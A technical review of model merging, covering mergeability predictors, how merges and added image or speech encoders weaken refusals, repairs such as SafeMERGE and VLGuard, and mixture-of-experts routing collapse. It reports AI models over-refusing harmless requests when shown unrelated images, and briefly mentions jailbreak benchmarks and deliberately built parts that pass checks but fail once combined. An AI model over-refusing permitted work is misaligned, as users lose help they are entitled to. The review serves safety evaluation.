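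The evidence that tasks matter is strong, but the claim about methods goes too far. The statistical test for methods treats the huge differences between tasks as noise, which can hide real differences between methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average loss was 66% with DARE and 22% with plain averaging. On one paraphrase task, the 7B Qwen model lost 15.9% with averaging and 37.0% with TIES. Three of the five methods also barely differed in practice. Averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP scored within three points of each other on every task with every Qwen model, as we would expect if the scaling made them nearly the same calculation. In the experiments of Aharon and colleagues, halving λ recovered about ten points in maths.

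Some of the largest losses come from WNLI, a GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to. The 14B Qwen specialist scored 84.5% and the averaged model scored 12.7%, a relative loss of 85%. But WNLI has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost the skill and guessed would score about 50%, a relative loss of 41%. According to *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), WNLI has 146 test examples and 71 development examples. The reported scores are multiples of 1/71, so Cao and colleagues evidently used the development set, in which one answer moves the score by 1.4 points.

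*GLUE* (2018), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that some sentences in that development set also occur in the training data, and that a model which memorised the training answers would get the matching questions wrong. This could explain scores well below chance. In 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* reported that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten the strategy of always giving WNLI's most common answer. The adapter groups are better evidence of collapse because they don't depend on this task.

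Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, got much milder results. They merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and tested six methods on 16 general benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, usually by less than 1%, while TIES scored close to the base model. The two studies are compatible if merging tends to preserve what the base model already knew and to lose what a single specialist added. In that case, a team that tested its merged model only on general benchmarks could miss a collapse.

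### Predicting the loss before merging

Cao and colleagues compared five possible warning signs. Four measure conflict between two task vectors: how often their values have opposite signs, how far apart the values are overall, how far apart they are where the signs differ, and whether the vectors point in similar directions. The fifth is the distance between two models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that their last layers produce. To calculate it, the researchers run every model on the same inputs, five from each task, and compare the hidden states of each pair.

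They tested the five measures on all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen 3B specialists. The distance between hidden states correlated with the merging loss for every method except DARE, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006. None of the four weight measures was significant at the 0.05 level (lowest p = 0.085). The share of opposite signs did not predict the loss even for TIES (p = 0.379), which is designed to resolve sign conflicts.

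With only 28 pairs, it would be easy to miss a weak relationship, and Cao and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled one out. The pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in seven of them. A single unusual model can therefore produce much of a correlation, and the WNLI model was by far the most unusual.

For larger groups, the study turns the distances into a merging difficulty score. It first rescales them into similarities, from 1 for the closest pair in the group to 0 for the most distant. A model's score is 1 divided by its average similarity to the others. The WNLI model had an average similarity of about 0.2 and a score of 4.9, while the other seven scored between 1.5 and 2.5. In all four groups Cao and colleagues examined, higher scores went with larger losses.

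They also used the score to repair a group of adapters. One task in the group had a difficulty score of 5.05 and lost 70.8% under TIES. When they replaced it with more compatible tasks, the worst loss in the group fell to 17.8% in one trial and 19.1% in another. Most of the improvement came from removing the bad task, since the second-worst task in the original group had lost only 15.5%. Anyone could have identified the bad task without the score by merging the group and looking at the results. The trials do show that the replacements didn't collapse, but with only two trials and no randomly chosen replacements for comparison, they can't show how much the score helped.

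The difficulty score can also miss serious failures. In a second adapter group, a task with a score of 1.62 lost between 30% and 58%, depending on the method, and another with a score of 1.94 lost between 40% and 55%. A third task had a higher score, 2.78, but never lost more than 16.3%. A team that rejected every task scoring above 2.5 would have excluded the third task and kept the two that failed.

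The rescaling also gives the closest pair in every group a similarity of 1, even if no two models in the group are compatible. The score can therefore rank the tasks within a group, but it can't be used to judge whether the group as a whole is safe to merge.

### A lower bound on the error

There is a simple geometric reason to expect trouble when hidden states are far apart. Suppose two models read the same input and produce hidden states a and b, a distance D apart, and the merged model produces m. A detour through m can't be shorter than the direct route from a to b, so

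D ≤ |a − m| + |m − b|.

At least one of the two distances on the right must therefore be D/2 or more, so its square is at least D²/4. If D = 6, the merged state has a squared error of at least 9 against one of the models. The argument doesn't depend on how m was produced, so the bound applies to every merging method. The midpoint between a and b has a squared error of exactly D²/4 against both.

For larger groups, Cao and colleagues let D be the greatest distance between any two models and d the number of values in a hidden state. Their theorem says that some merge keeps the worst squared error to at most

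D² × d / (2(d + 1)),

which is close to D²/2 in a large model. The paper's introduction presents the same quantity as a minimum that no weighted average of the models can beat. That is a mistake, because with two models the midpoint achieves about half of it. The theorem itself goes wrong in the other direction by calling D²/4 the lowest attainable error for any number of models. If three hidden states are all a distance D apart, the best available point is the centre of the triangle, where the squared error is D²/3. With eight such states it is 7D²/16.

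The claim that a merge can reach a given hidden state needs the extra assumption that averaging two models' weights roughly averages their hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, where the loss (the model's error on its training task) stays about the same along the straight line between two sets of weights. But equal loss doesn't imply averaged hidden states. For example, a unit might output its weight if the weight is positive and zero otherwise. If its weight is −2 in one model and 2 in the other, its outputs are 0 and 2, which average to 1. But the average weight is 0, so the merged unit outputs 0. If the later layers ignore this unit, the loss is still the same along the whole line.

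The known implication is the reverse. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) shows that if hidden states average in this way, the loss is equal, and it describes the averaging as the much stronger condition. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, 2024) found that models fine-tuned on different tasks may not have equal loss along the line, but that their hidden states still average approximately, in both image and text models. The assumption is therefore probably reasonable for many fine-tuned models, but the evidence for it is these observations, not Cao and colleagues' derivation. The lower bound of D²/4 doesn't depend on the assumption.

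The bound also doesn't predict how much ability a merged model will lose. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and the model outputs "yes" whenever the first is positive. Two specialists with states (1, 10) and (1, −10) are 20 apart, so the squared error must be at least 100, but their midpoint, (1, 0), still produces "yes", as both specialists do. Specialists with states (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0) are only 1.5 apart, but their midpoint, (0.25, 0), produces "yes" where the second specialist doesn't. The distance between hidden states can be a useful warning sign, but we can only learn by experiment how large a distance is too large.

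### Other predictors and how to use them

A team could also predict whether a merge will work from how well the base model already does each task. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained 639 adapters that each corrected one factual mistake in a small Llama model. They repeatedly merged each adapter with randomly chosen others and recorded how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model had been close to the right answer. On 81 tasks from Lots-of-LoRAs, adapters also survived merging better when the base model's initial accuracy was higher. This makes sense if merging weakens each adapter's change, because a weakened change can still be enough for a task that needed only a small one.

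Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability is mainly a property of the individual update, since the most robust corrections survived regardless of what they were merged with. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, disagree. They merged 190 pairs of image classifiers by five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measures. No single measure was enough, and the useful measures differed between methods. The most consistent predictor was the distance between the models' gradients, which indicate how further training would change the weights. Measures based on hidden states added almost nothing for one of the two image models tested and a little for the other, so Cao and colleagues' finding may not apply to image models.

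The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Rahamim and colleagues asked whether one update survives merging, while the image study scored both members of a pair, so its results depend on the partner by design. The image study's best predictions correlated at 0.70 with the actual results on new tasks, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

The predictors are accurate enough to help a team decide which merges to try first, but not to approve one. Eight candidate models can form 247 groups of two or more, which is a lot to merge and test. A sensible order is to check the base versions and sizes, test each part alone, and then start with models that have similar hidden states and whose tasks the base model can nearly do. The team should test the merged model on each specialist task separately, because an average can hide a collapse. The averaged 14B Qwen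 model had a mean loss of 19% across its eight tasks, but lost less than 8% on five of them. The team also has to retest refusals, which none of these predictors measures.

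## Retesting safety behaviour after weights or encoders are joined

A merged model can do well on every specialist task and still have stopped refusing dangerous requests. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, give an example from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 63.1% to 62.8%. But the share of dangerous requests that it answered harmfully rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. MMLU can't detect this kind of change because it has no questions that a model should refuse.

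Merging can also sharply lower a model's safety score while barely changing how well it follows instructions. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. A Gemma model with 12 billion weights, mixed at 90% instruction-tuned and 10% base, followed 76.2% of instructions in a standard test, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned model alone. On ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark where higher scores are safer, the mixed model scored 58.2, compared with 86.4 for the instruction-tuned model and 43.2 for the base model. Mixing in 10% of the base model therefore removed about two thirds of the improvement from instruction tuning.

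Measuring how often the merged model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The team also has to check that the merged model answers harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. Some models also have to judge degrees of harm. For example, a hospital's message filter may need to distinguish a careless question about medicines from a request for help poisoning someone.

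### A merge that kept refusal and lost judgement

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured all three behaviours in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, on about 9,000 examples to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. They fine-tuned another copy on about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They then merged the two copies in equal parts by four methods.

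| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

A team that tested only refusals would probably have approved all four merges. The merged models also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, but they inherited this fault from the refusal model, which refused 26% on its own.

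The loss of the ability to grade harm is closer to a coherence failure. The refusal model couldn't grade harm either, but it hadn't been trained to. The classifier was supposed to supply that skill and had passed its test.

Guessing among four equally common levels would give 25%, so a score near zero means that the model mostly didn't produce a valid grade. The starting model had the same problem. The merged models may therefore still partly recognise degrees of harm but fail to report them in the expected form. The paper's claim that refusal "overwrites recognition" is thus stronger than its evidence, although software that needs the grades is affected either way.

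Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the lengths of the task vectors. The two vectors hardly conflicted in direction, since they were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011). But the refusal vector was four to five times longer in every layer, and TIES favours larger values. Where the two vectors had values with opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal vector's value 73.5% of the time.

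The vectors' lengths explain less about plain averaging, which halves both vectors regardless. Half of the classifier's change may be too little to produce grades, whatever else the merge adds. Averaging the classifier with the unchanged starting model would test this.

The researchers also retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, to match the classifier, and repeated the merges. The share of its weights that had moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. Averaging and SLERP now graded 10.5% correctly and TIES 0.4%, slightly worse than before, although grading should have recovered if the size of the weight changes were the whole explanation. Only DARE with TIES changed as predicted. Its grading accuracy rose to 20.0%, while its refusal of jailbreaks fell to 29.2% and it answered 92.4% of harmless requests. Those last two figures are close to the starting model's.

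Choudhary and colleagues still regard size as the immediate cause. They concede that the retrained refusal model was also weaker on its own, refusing 77.0% of jailbreaks, so the rerun changed two things at once. The size explanation remains plausible for DARE with TIES. The rerun is evidence against it for averaging and SLERP, but this evidence isn't conclusive because the paper doesn't report how long the new refusal vector was.

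Inspecting the merged weights would not have revealed the loss. The classifier needed 76 of the model's 104 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Each merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of those heads, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly.

These results all come from one very small model, one pair of skills and one mixing ratio. They show that a merge can preserve refusal while losing judgement, but not how often that happens or whether larger models are less vulnerable.

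### One unsafe parent

The best-known early result on merging and safety concerns a simpler problem. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general-purpose models that usually refused harmful requests with specialists that often didn't. On 1,733 unsafe prompts, a Mistral model responded safely 91.5% of the time, a science specialist 64.8%, and a TIES merge of the two 72.7%. The merge's science accuracy was 53.7%, higher than either parent's, so a team that checked only accuracy would have considered it a success.

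The paper's subtitle is "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", but the bad model's fault is an inherited one.

Some of the merged models were less safe than inheritance alone would suggest. In one experiment, Hammoud and colleagues merged three models with safety scores of 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0%, using an automatic search to find the mixing weights that worked best on specialist questions. The resulting TIES merge scored 49.1%, almost 16 points below its worst parent. The parents' scores were a sign of a problem, but they didn't set a lower limit on the merged model's score. Someone could also deliberately build parts that pass their own checks but fail once combined, so the merged model needs its own test even when every parent looks safe.

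The remedy was to add harmful questions and suitable refusals to the data that guided the search. This raised the three-model merge's safety score to 76.6%. It also raised the score for a merge of Llama 3 with a biology specialist from 79.8% to 96.0%, while biology accuracy stayed about the same. The method needs at least one parent model that refuses well, because otherwise there are no refusals to learn from.

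### Is the base model a safety floor?

Instruction tuning makes models far too confident in their answers. Hu and colleagues reduced this overconfidence, and often improved accuracy, by moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model. Since this could also weaken safety training, they tested mixtures in steps of 10%. They also argued more generally that the risk is limited because the base model is already public. It therefore forms a "Safety Floor", and any merge of the base and tuned models is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

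The paper's measurements don't fully support this. All nine mixtures of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, while the base model scored 60.3. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the mixtures answered up to 62.5% of questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the base model and 58.4% for the instruction-tuned one. These differences are small and may be noise, and neither benchmark measures refusals. But "inherently" is justified only if there is a reason why a merge can't fall outside the range of its parents, and the paper's main finding is that merges often do so in accuracy.

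I think the argument works better as a claim about publishing the merged model. When both parent models are public, anyone can download and merge them within minutes, so publishing the result gives a malicious user little new. This applies to merging a public base model with its own public instruction-tuned version, but not to merges that include a private model or add a specialist model with dangerous knowledge.

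For a company that wants to replace its assistant with a merged model, the relevant comparison is with the instruction-tuned model its customers were using. For the Gemma mixture, that means a drop from 86.4 to 58.2. A merged model may also be more useful to a malicious user than the base model, because it follows instructions more often. The Gemma base model followed 19.4% of instructions, whereas the 90% mixture followed 76.2%.

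### Repairing refusals by merging

Since merging can transfer refusals, engineers can also use it to restore them. SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, repairs a model whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning with an adapter. It needs a second adapter, which the engineer trains on a small set of harmful requests with safe answers. It then works layer by layer:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's weights to get V, a rough record of what safety training changed in that layer.
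2. Project the fine-tuned adapter's change, ΔW, onto V, using C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the size of V.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If it is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace ΔW with a weighted average of ΔW and the safe adapter's change. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Djuhera and colleagues tried SafeMERGE on four models, each fine-tuned for maths and for medical questions. Fine-tuning left the models giving harmful answers to between 12.5% and 28.3% of one set of dangerous requests. SafeMERGE reduced this to between 7.5% and 11.1%, and accuracy on the new task never fell by more than half a point.

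For Llama 2, fine-tuned on maths, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.0% to 27.8%, then fell to 7.5%. Its MMLU score stayed between 23.4% and 23.6% throughout. This stability offers little reassurance, because MMLU questions have four options and the model was doing no better than guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeAlign, a method that adds the task vectors of a specialist model and an instruction-tuned model to their common base, both at full strength. A medical version of Llama 3 responded safely to 29.7% of a set of hostile prompts before merging and 98.3% after. Its average score on medical tests went from 61.4% to 61.3%.

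Some losses don't show in the averages. A finance model's average score stayed within half a point, but its accuracy on conversational questions about financial reports fell from 74.4% to 67.6%. Thakkar and colleagues also found that the method made a coding model safer but made a maths model less safe and worse at maths.

The main comparisons for SafeMERGE and MergeAlign leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous. The MergeAlign model's medical scores show that it still answers exam questions, but it might refuse a worried parent who asks which household chemicals are poisonous. The Gemma study is a reason not to assume that a model with a 98% refusal rate still answers such harmless requests.

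### Attaching an encoder

Attaching an image encoder to a language model can stop the model's refusals from working, even if engineers leave its weights unchanged. The encoder usually produces lists of numbers that differ in length from those the language model takes in, so a small network between the two, called a projection layer, converts them.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, explain how engineers usually train this layer. They show the system images with captions, freeze the encoder and the language model, and adjust only the projection weights W to minimise

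−log P(caption | f_W(H)),

where H is the encoder's output and f_W(H) is what the projection layer makes of it. The loss is small when the language model finds the right caption likely. A second stage then trains on questions and answers about images, and this stage usually changes the language model too.

The caption loss depends on whether the model produces the right words and doesn't require image embeddings to resemble text embeddings. In one LLaVA model, a widely used open system, Yang and colleagues found that image embeddings were more than 30 times as far from text embeddings as text embeddings were from each other. The language model learned to refuse based on the internal states that text produces, and an image can move those states into a region that safety training never covered. *VLM-Guard*, a 2025 paper on repairing such models, adds that the shift blurs the difference between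 harmful and harmless requests, which is clear in the language model alone.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA on 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of them. The rate was 56.9% when a blank image replaced the original, 5.5% when a written caption replaced it, and 1.9% with no image.

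The blank image is the most informative condition because it contains nothing that could make a request more persuasive. The low rate without images also shows that the second training stage did not erase the refusals. The result is a good example of a coherence failure, since the language model refused when used without the encoder, and the encoder can't answer requests at all.

The size of the effect depends on the requests. The same model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts with an image and 12.7% without one. Yang and colleagues report a much larger average difference over several benchmarks, 50.4% with images and 12.4% for text alone. Some of those benchmarks put the harmful content in the image and pair it with harmless text, so removing the image may also have removed the harmful content. Their figures for HADES are a fairer comparison because its written requests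 are themselves harmful, and the unsafe rate there rose from 26.1% to 68.3% with related photographs.

They also found that models with a larger gap between image and text embeddings gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation fits the explanation, but it comes from only a handful of models, which also differed in other ways.

### Harm in the text and harm in the image

Newer models handle the LLaVA problem much better. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The tests covered 472 harmful intentions and varied the written request and the image separately. The neutral request asked the model to list the steps of the activity the image showed.

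| Written request | Image | Refusal rates of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 79.2–99.6% |
| Harmful | Blank | 71.8–98.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful picture | 67.8–99.5% |
| Neutral | Harmful picture | 10.4–93.4% |
| Neutral | Harmful words | 61.7–100.0% |
| Harmless | None | 0.9–6.1% |
| Harmless | Harmful picture | 3.5–41.6% |

When the written request was harmful, adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by less than four points in six of the ten models. Two models became clearly less likely to refuse. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. The rate of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 85.6% to 95.6%.

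Refusals were much less reliable when only the picture was harmful. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the neutral requests with harmful pictures, but 89.2% when the image contained harmful words. Reading words in an image apparently triggers the refusals the model learned from text. The judge recorded only whether the model refused, so some of the answers may have been harmless. For example, a model that mistook a picture of bomb-making for a chemistry lesson might have given harmless instructions.

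Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models and found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, that drove refusals of harmful text. Replacing these neurons' activity with its average on safe requests lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons, and disabling them had no consistent effect. Whatever these models have learned about harmful pictures seems to be spread over many more components.

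Joining separate parts can't be the whole explanation, though. According to their developers, four of the ten models were natively multimodal, meaning that they weren't made by adding an encoder to a finished language model. These four include both the model that refused the neutral requests with harmful pictures least often (10.4%) and the one that refused them most often (93.4%). An assessor therefore can't infer much from how a model was assembled and has to test it with harmful pictures either way.

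Text-only tests can also underestimate the damage from later training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with 4 billion weights on a narrow set of harmful examples. Its misalignment score was 41.2 in text-only tests and 70.7 in tests that included images.

Images can also make models too cautious. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of harmless requests without an image and 41.6% when they came with an unrelated harmful image. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found that models given safety instructions often declined to answer visual questions that they had answered correctly without those instructions. The models answered again when the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal, so the visual information was still available to them.

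### Speech

Speech models have the same problem, and how the encoder is connected to the language model seems to affect it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares two models after fine-tuning on harmless questions, either as recordings or as transcripts. In AF3, a projection layer compresses the encoder's output into a region far from the text representations. Fine-tuning on recordings weakened the model's internal refusal signal, but fine-tuning on transcripts did not. Qwen2.5-Omni has no compressing layer, and its speech and text representations overlap. Both kinds of fine-tuning weakened its refusal signal, and transcripts weakened it more than recordings did.

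Whether speech or text is the riskier input can depend on the model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 gave somewhat more toxic responses to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to written ones. A team that fine-tunes a speech model should therefore repeat its refusal tests with both spoken and written prompts, even if it trained on only one.

### Which repairs work for images

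Yang and colleagues tried to bring image embeddings closer to text embeddings from the start by adding a penalty to the caption loss for the distance between them. On HADES with related photographs, this lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside the image, it had almost no effect (59.0% to 58.8%). Combining the penalty with a more robust image encoder lowered the average unsafe rate over all benchmarks from 50.4% to 33.5%. The paper's introduction describes its combined defences as "on par with text-only LLMs", but the text-only average was 12.4%.

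Liu and colleagues instead correct the model's hidden states while it is running. Let h(x, image) be the hidden state for request x with an image, h(x, blank) the state with a blank image, and h(x) the state for the text alone. The corrected state is

h* = h(x, image) + α[h(x) − h(x, blank)],

where α sets the strength. The bracket estimates the shift that any image causes, so adding it should cancel the shift and keep what the model has learned from this particular image. In their main test, the unsafe rate of the 7-billion-weight LLaVA fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, and its accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

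The correction was less successful against other attacks. When Yang and colleagues applied it to a version of LLaVA, the unsafe rate on HADES with related photographs fell only to 53.1%, and on FigStep it rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. The text in FigStep is harmless, so the rise makes sense if the correction moves the model towards its response to the text alone.

Training on safety examples that include images did best in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Two versions of this approach, called VLGuard, lowered the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 2.0% and 0.2%, and science accuracy stayed within about a point of the original. It takes more work, since someone has to collect the examples and retrain the model. It also addresses the cause more directly, because it trains the model to refuse in the situations where its text-trained refusals had failed. But the requests were harmful as text, so the comparison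 didn't test whether the trained models would refuse when only the picture is harmful.

Any of these repairs could also make a model refuse harmless requests. *SARSteer* (2025), which steers speech models towards refusal, includes matched pairs of harmful and harmless spoken questions in its evaluation. Repairs to models that take images need the same kind of test, with pairs in which only the picture differs.

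## Training a router and detecting routing collapse

A merged model uses all its weights on every input, while a mixture of experts uses only the experts that its router selects. An expert that the router never selects contributes nothing, however good it is, so engineers have to check how often the router selects each expert as well as how good the experts are.

### From scores to a choice of experts

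For each token x, the router calculates a score sᵢ(x) for every expert i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)).

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so with k = 2 the output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.

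The other two experts learn nothing from this token because they did not contribute to the output. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) points out that experts that the router rarely selects may therefore go untrained for a long time. This causes the feedback that Shazeer and colleagues observed, and even a small early lead from random starting weights may start it.

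### Balancing the load

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, give the standard formula:

L = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ.

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one expert per token, the penalty is:

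- 4α × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1α if the router uses all four equally
- 4α × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08α if one expert takes 70% and the others 10% each
- 4α × (1 × 1) = 4α if one expert takes everything

The formula uses both fᵢ and Pᵢ because training can't adjust fᵢ directly. A tiny change in the router's weights usually doesn't change which expert each token goes to, so fᵢ stays the same, but it does change the probabilities that Pᵢ measures. The penalty therefore pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to the number of tokens it received.

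If α is too large, this penalty can interfere with the main task. Suppose 40% of the training text is medical and one of the four experts handles it best. Equal use would force the router to send some of that text to worse experts. Molodtsov and colleagues warn that this conflict can slow training or limit the model's final quality. Experts that all receive a similar mixture of text may also learn the same things, which makes them redundant even though the load is balanced.

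Bias-based balancing avoids the extra penalty, so the training loss no longer contains two competing aims. The system adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score before choosing the top k. It lowers the bias for experts that have recently received too many tokens and raises it for those that have received too few. An expert with a score of 1.7 and a bias of 0.2 then beats one with a score of 2.0 and a bias of −0.2. A large bias can still send tokens to an expert that handles them worse.

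If engineers only want to keep their hardware evenly busy, they may not need to change the router's choices. They can copy a popular expert onto several devices, as Li notes. Better balance also doesn't always reduce quality. Molodtsov and colleagues balanced the load between groups of experts while encouraging the router to commit to a few experts within each group. After training on 58 billion tokens, their model had 40% better balance than OLMoE-7B, a comparable open model, and 5.6% lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better.

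### How a small lead becomes permanent

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the feedback to two experts and one equation. Each time the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to a. Both scores also decay at a rate γ. If y is the first expert's score minus the second's, then on average

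dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

The term tanh(y/2T) is the difference between the two experts' probabilities. A higher temperature T makes these probabilities more equal. The term h is any outside advantage the first expert has, such as data that suits it.

When h = 0, the outcome depends on whether a is greater than 2γT. Below this threshold, decay is stronger than reinforcement and the experts return to equal use. Above it, any small lead grows until decay and reinforcement balance again. With γ = T = 1 the threshold is 2, and at a = 3 one expert, determined by chance, ends up with about 93% of the tokens.

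Above the threshold, the router's state also depends on its history. At a = 4, a router that has settled on the first expert stays there until the second has an outside advantage of more than about 1.07. If unbalanced data started the collapse, correcting the data only brings h back to zero, which isn't enough to undo it. Balancing can undo the collapse by weakening the reinforcement. In the model, a correction of strength ρ replaces a with a − ρ, so at a = 4 the lopsided states disappear once ρ reaches 2.

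Kiselev's simulations roughly matched these predictions, but they mostly simulated the same update rule, so they test the mathematics rather than real routers. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, which came closer to practice, Kiselev added an outside bias towards one of two trained experts. Without a balancing penalty, a larger bias made the use of the experts more uneven and lowered accuracy. With the penalty, the load stayed more even and accuracy didn't fall in the same way.

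Because the bias was imposed from outside, this experiment shows the harm that collapse can do, but not that feedback caused the collapse. The harm also appeared only when the experts were very small. When they were large enough for one to do the whole task, collapse hardly affected accuracy. A team that finds an unused expert should therefore measure what the system loses before assuming it needs repair.

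### Why a neglected expert recovers slowly

Even if a neglected expert becomes the better choice, the router may take a long time to use it again. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trace the delay to the softmax function. Let p be the neglected expert's probability in a router with two experts. When p is small, training changes the expert's score only a little, because the expert has little influence on the output. The change in score then has only a small effect on the probability. Each of these steps contributes a factor of p(1 − p), so

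dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² × g,

where g measures how much better the neglected expert is than the other. If g stays the same and p starts at a small value ε, recovery takes about 1/(2εg). With g = 1, that is about 50 units of time from a starting probability of 0.01 and about 5,000 from 0.0001, or roughly a hundred times as long.

With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If the experts with the largest shares are also performing worst, training lowers their scores, which raises the probability of every other expert. Recovery time can then grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. An expert starting at a probability of 0.0001 would take less than four times as long to return to 0.05 as one starting at 0.01.

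These formulas assume plain gradient descent and a router that mixes the outputs of all the experts. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update, so a small gradient doesn't always produce a small step. Choosing only the top k experts can make matters worse, because an expert that is never selected is never tested, even if it has become useful.

Xu and colleagues also ran training experiments on a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token. They suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers and set its average probability to a chosen starting value. They then continued training in two runs, with identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. One run used ordinary training. In the other, they removed part of the signal that could teach the router to prefer the suppressed expert to a rival on one class of news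 text. They counted an expert as recovered if its average probability was at least 0.05 in two consecutive checks within 1,024 steps.

| Starting probability | Recovered in ordinary training | Recovered with the signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.02 | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 0.04 | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Removing the signal delayed recovery by 44 steps on average, from 796 to 841. In a second set of runs, where each expert could process only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps. Both averages count an expert that never recovered as taking 1,024 steps, so they probably understate the delay.

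The results show that this part of the signal helps experts recover. They don't test the formula 1/(2εg), because the starting values span only a factor of eight and an expert that starts lower also has to rise further. They do give a practical reason to act early, since in ordinary training an expert at 0.04 usually recovered within the period, while one at 0.005 usually didn't.

### What to monitor

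Engineers often summarise balance with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the experts' token counts divided by their mean. It is 0 when four experts receive equal numbers of tokens and about 1.73 when one receives them all. Teams should calculate it separately for each layer, since an average over the whole model can hide a collapsed layer. They should also record the average probability the router assigns to each expert. If two experts received no tokens in the last batch, one with a probability of 0.01 is much more likely to receive tokens later than one with 0.0001.

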